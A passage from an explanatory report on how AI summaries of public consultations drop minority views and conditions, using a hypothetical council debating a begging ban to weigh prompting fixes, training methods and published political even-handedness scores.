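| The resident supports a ban on begging near schools but not a town-wide ban, which would punish people for being poor. The resident says gangs organise the begging. | 3 of 6 |
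| The resident supports a ban near schools only if the shelter opens first, opposes a town-wide one as punishing poverty, and is unsure whether gangs organise the begging. | 5 of 6 |

The rewrite fits in the condition by shortening the reason and mentioning the resident only once. It still leaves out that the talk of gangs came from neighbours, a detail a councillor can do without but a police officer would want.

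The council could instruct a model to keep every condition in the same sentence as the position it limits, and to shorten reasons before dropping conditions. This instruction might work better than a request for accuracy because it specifies what to keep. The council should first test it on letters whose conditions someone has already marked.

### Counting opinions before summarising them

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested a prompt that tells a model to count opinions before summarising them. People tend to reason better about "3 out of 100" than about an abstract probability, and the researchers expected models to benefit similarly. Given eight product reviews, the model first counts the positive and negative ones, then writes a summary that reflects those numbers.

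The researchers tried this on five models, using 900 sets of eight reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75 to 25 one way or the other. One measure is how unevenly a summary represents the two sides compared with the source, so a lower score is better.

On its own, the counting prompt made the four larger models' summaries of lopsided reviews 1 to 3% worse. When the researchers combined it with an instruction to be fair, to act as an unbiased person or to think step by step, their scores improved by about 4 to 9% compared with the same instruction without counting. These gains were small, typically from 0.12 to 0.11. The gains on lopsided sets of tweets were usually below 5%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did 5 to 9% worse on lopsided reviews when told to count and think step by step. In one published example, it skipped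 the counting.

Summaries were fairest when the researchers put the correct counts in the prompt. The council could do the same by counting its letters before asking for a summary, but it would have to choose the categories carefully. If it counted only supporters and opponents of a ban, the resident who wants the shelter first would count as an ordinary supporter, and even a perfectly proportional summary would drop that condition.

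### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling as a remedy for typical answers. It requires changing only the prompt. The user asks for, say, five responses, each with its probability. A model that would write the same story every time it was asked for one may then produce five different stories.

In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as answers requested one at a time. People who rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also noticed the difference.

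| Task | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all the gain for jokes came from asking for a list, while the gain for stories came from adding the probabilities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave more variety than asking for one or two at a time.

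Verbalized sampling also recovers some of the variety that post-training removes. After preference training, a 70-billion-parameter model kept 24% of its original variety in poems when asked for a single poem, and 67% with verbalized sampling. The method lowered quality somewhat, but larger models lost less quality than smaller ones and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety. It also requires a user who needs only one answer to generate and read five.

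A council preparing for objections to a ban could use this method, and could ask only for responses with a probability below 10%. But the probabilities are the model's own estimates, so they can't replace a count of residents. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on creative writing, simulated conversations and factual lists, but not on summaries of real people's opinions. A summary has to include the views in the letters, but five varied summaries could all leave out the shelter.

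A related method asks the model to answer from several standpoints and averages the results. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) varies the age, gender and religion of these standpoints, and gives an example in which the distance between the model's answers and real survey answers fell from 0.169 to 0.019, where 0 would be a perfect match. The method can correct the proportions of answers, but it relies on persona prompts and predicts which option people choose, not why they choose it.

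### Summarising each part separately

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, 15 of them for summaries. One method splits a text into thirds, summarises each in up to a third of the summary's total length, and joins the results. Mirostat continually adjusts the temperature to keep the wording about equally predictable throughout. Another method makes negative words less likely. The table shows how these methods changed Llama 3 8B's summaries of product reviews.

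| Method | Similarity to the source | Tone changed | Opening favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.843 | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Separate summaries of each third | 0.910 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Mirostat | 0.902 | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Fewer negative words | 0.858 | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Warning about bias | 0.889 | 15.2% | 22.9% |

Every method made summaries more similar to their sources, but also raised the share of summaries that favoured the opening. For separate summaries, the average bias towards the opening grew much less than the share did. An ordinary summary was on average 0.018 more similar to the opening of a review than to its middle, and the new method raised this difference to 0.021. The share doubled because more summaries passed the fixed cut-off of 0.05, even though they covered the middle and end better than before.

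The effects on tone depended on the model and the text. Mirostat slightly reduced Llama 3 8B's changes of tone in reviews but raised them from 22% to 31% in news interviews. Separate summaries cut Phi-3 mini's changes in reviews from 34.5% to 22.6% but raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 14.9% to 20.7%. Making negative words less likely gave Llama 3 8B its best result for tone in reviews, but this could turn a resident's angry letter into a polite one.

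Splitting a text is most useful when a condition comes long after the position it limits. If a letter supported a ban on page one and mentioned the shelter on page three, separate summaries of each page would probably keep both. But they might lose the link between the two, because the model would summarise the condition without having the position it limits. Someone should check the combined summary for that link.

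### Reserving space for rare reasons

A strictly proportional summary leaves almost no room for rare views. If a 60-word summary gave equal space to each of the council's 100 letters, the three residents who reported harassment by pupils would get fewer than two words. Stating their reason takes six words: "Pupils harass the people who beg." Another five residents gave the reason "People have nowhere to go until the shelter opens", which takes nine.

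The council could reserve 15 of the 60 words for these two reasons. That would give eight residents a quarter of the summary, which could make their views look more common than they are, so the summary should include how many people gave each reason. Enríquez and colleagues describe research by Braley and others in which accurate charts of how opinion was split increased agreement between political parties. But an earlier experiment on simulated discussions found that numbers can also add to the pressure to side with the majority.

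Someone still has to decide which rare reasons to include. A good test is whether a reason could change the decision, as harassment by pupils could. An official who applies this test will sometimes be wrong, and will have some influence over what councillors read.

### Linked quotations and review by the people summarised

A summary can link each claim to the words that support it, so that a councillor can check "one resident supports a ban" against the resident's letter. But an exact quotation can still mislead if it is cut short. "I would support a ban near the schools" leaves out the resident's condition, which begins "but only if". Software should show at least the whole sentence, and preferably the sentences around it.

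Links help only readers who follow them, and in one of the experiments on learning, most people didn't follow them. In a small town, a quotation could also reveal who wrote it, so residents should know before they write whether the council will publish their words.

Some systems select statements that participants wrote instead of rewriting them. Enríquez and colleagues prefer finding agreement in people's own statements to generating a new statement for them to agree on, and they describe software that picks out responses with support from different groups. Selecting statements keeps the conditions each writer put on their view, but it favours statements that many people like, so an unusual condition may never appear.

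The residents are best placed to notice that a condition is missing. Enríquez and colleagues call for ways for participants to report that a system has misrepresented them, but their position paper does not test any. The closest evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, where users' criticisms of a draft led to a more popular statement that gave the minority more weight. However, that process aimed to win agreement, not to represent each person accurately.

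To check accuracy, the council could send each resident the sentence about them and ask whether it leaves out anything that would change their vote. Replying takes a minute or two, but the check delays the summary, and people who sleep rough may be the hardest to reach. If the council can't ask everyone, it could start with residents whose letters contain "only if", "unless" or "I don't know".

### Training a model to keep more views

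Training can address the problem closer to its source. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to give answers in the proportions they state, instead of nearly always giving the most common one. After successful training, a model that puts support for the shelter condition at 15% should express that support in about 15 of 100 simulated letters. If the real figure were 5%, the letters would reproduce the model's error.

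*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes several others. One, DivPO, keeps good but rare answers when developers select training examples. Another, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on many different valid answers. Collecting more ratings of the usual kind is unlikely to be enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that if raters prefer typical answers, a model that learns their preferences perfectly will also learn that bias, however many ratings there are.

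Developers could also reward a model for covering more viewpoints, which is the aim of *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They would have to penalise it for adding views that nobody holds, and would need a reliable list of the views people do hold. For a local dispute about begging, that list would have to come from the residents, and collecting it would already give the council much of what it wanted from the model.

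### What developers' rules ask for

Anthropic publishes some of the rules it gives its model Claude for political questions. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic uses Claude's standing instructions to tell it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to "pass the Ideological Turing Test" when describing opposing views. Anthropic calls its work on Claude's character experimental and says it regularly revises Claude's traits.

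Anthropic's published test checks whether a model responds equally well to paired requests from opposing political sides across 150 topics, which is an easier standard to meet. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes two further measures: whether responses acknowledge counterarguments, with words such as "however", and how often the model refuses to answer.

| Model | Even-handedness | Reported |
|---|---|---|
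| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | November 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 96% | November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | November 2025 |
| Llama 4 | 66% | November 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | April 2026 |

Anthropic published the two April 2026 scores in an update on election safeguards. The company designed the test and used its own model as the grader, but two competitors scored higher than both of its models in 2025, which is evidence against simple favouritism. The low score for Llama 4 is the least certain, because the two graders differed most on that model when Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade responses to 250 of the prompts.

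*Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI said in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its earlier models on OpenAI's own test. This is compatible with GPT-5's lower score on Anthropic's test, which compared it with competitors' models. Anthropic accepts that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

### How equal treatment can flatten a question

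Suppose residents hold five positions on begging:

- Ban it across the whole town now.
- Ban it near the schools now.
- Ban it near the schools once the shelter opens.
- Employ street wardens instead of banning it.
- Do nothing.

A test of even-handedness might ask a model for one essay in favour of a ban and one against. If both essays were equally good, the model would get full marks even if neither mentioned the shelter or the wardens. Five positions make ten possible pairs, and this test would cover only one. A model that learned to answer in this format would have to count the resident who wants the shelter to come first as either for or against the ban, and either choice would misreport their view.

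Many questions divide people in more complicated ways than into a majority and a minority. *Demographic Pluralism* examined survey questions asked in different countries and found no clear majority answer in 56.8% of question-country pairs. Some of those pairs may be even splits between two answers, so the figure doesn't show how many questions split people among several.

Equal treatment can also create *false balance*, where a text makes two positions look equally well supported when they are not. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that summaries often don't match the proportions in their sources. On one measure, about 67% of the summaries of tweets were unfair, and two thirds of the sets of tweets were lopsided. The most likely explanation is that the models gave both parties similar space whatever the tweets contained. Adding the counting step changed the share of unfair summaries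 by at most about one percentage point in the larger models.

Another of their measures classifies each sentence by party. On this measure, GPT-4o's summaries were 0.10 away from the source when most tweets were Democratic, 0.33 away when the tweets were evenly split and 0.55 away when most were Republican. If these distances are simple differences in proportions, they are consistent with 80 to 85% of summary sentences leaning Democratic in all three cases. The two measures differ on which way the summaries leaned, but on both, the lean hardly changed with the mix of tweets. The counting prompt may also have given mixed instructions, because it included a request for a "balanced summary" as well as one that reflected the counts.

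### When the aims conflict

Balance can also conflict with accuracy when a claim is factual. Suppose the police had investigated and found no gangs behind the begging. Giving equal space to the rumour and the finding would mislead readers about the evidence, but leaving out the rumour would hide what 12 residents believe. The summary could report both, giving the number of residents who believe the rumour and naming the police as the source of the finding, but this would take more words than reporting either one alone.

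Longer summaries can cover more, but fewer people will finish them. One compromise is to put the positions and their conditions at the top and the reasons below, and to link to the letters. Many readers will stop after the first few lines, so a condition that would change how someone votes belongs there, even if a reason has to move down.

Readers may not ask for a fuller account of a view. Enríquez and colleagues warn that users may prefer "simplification to nuance", so training a model only to satisfy readers could make flattening worse. A councillor in a hurry might ask how many residents are for the ban and how many are against it. Suppose that of 100 residents, 45 want the ban now, 40 oppose it, and 15 would accept it only after the shelter opens. If the model counts those 15 as supporters, it will report 60 to 40 in favour. But they would oppose a ban that came before the shelter, so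 a ban starting tomorrow would have 45 supporters and 55 opponents.

"45 for, 40 against, 15 only after the shelter opens" is still a short answer. The councillor may leave out the residents' reasons, but has no right to waive a resident's condition. If a form allows only "for" or "against", the council should leave the 15 out of both totals and state how many it left out.
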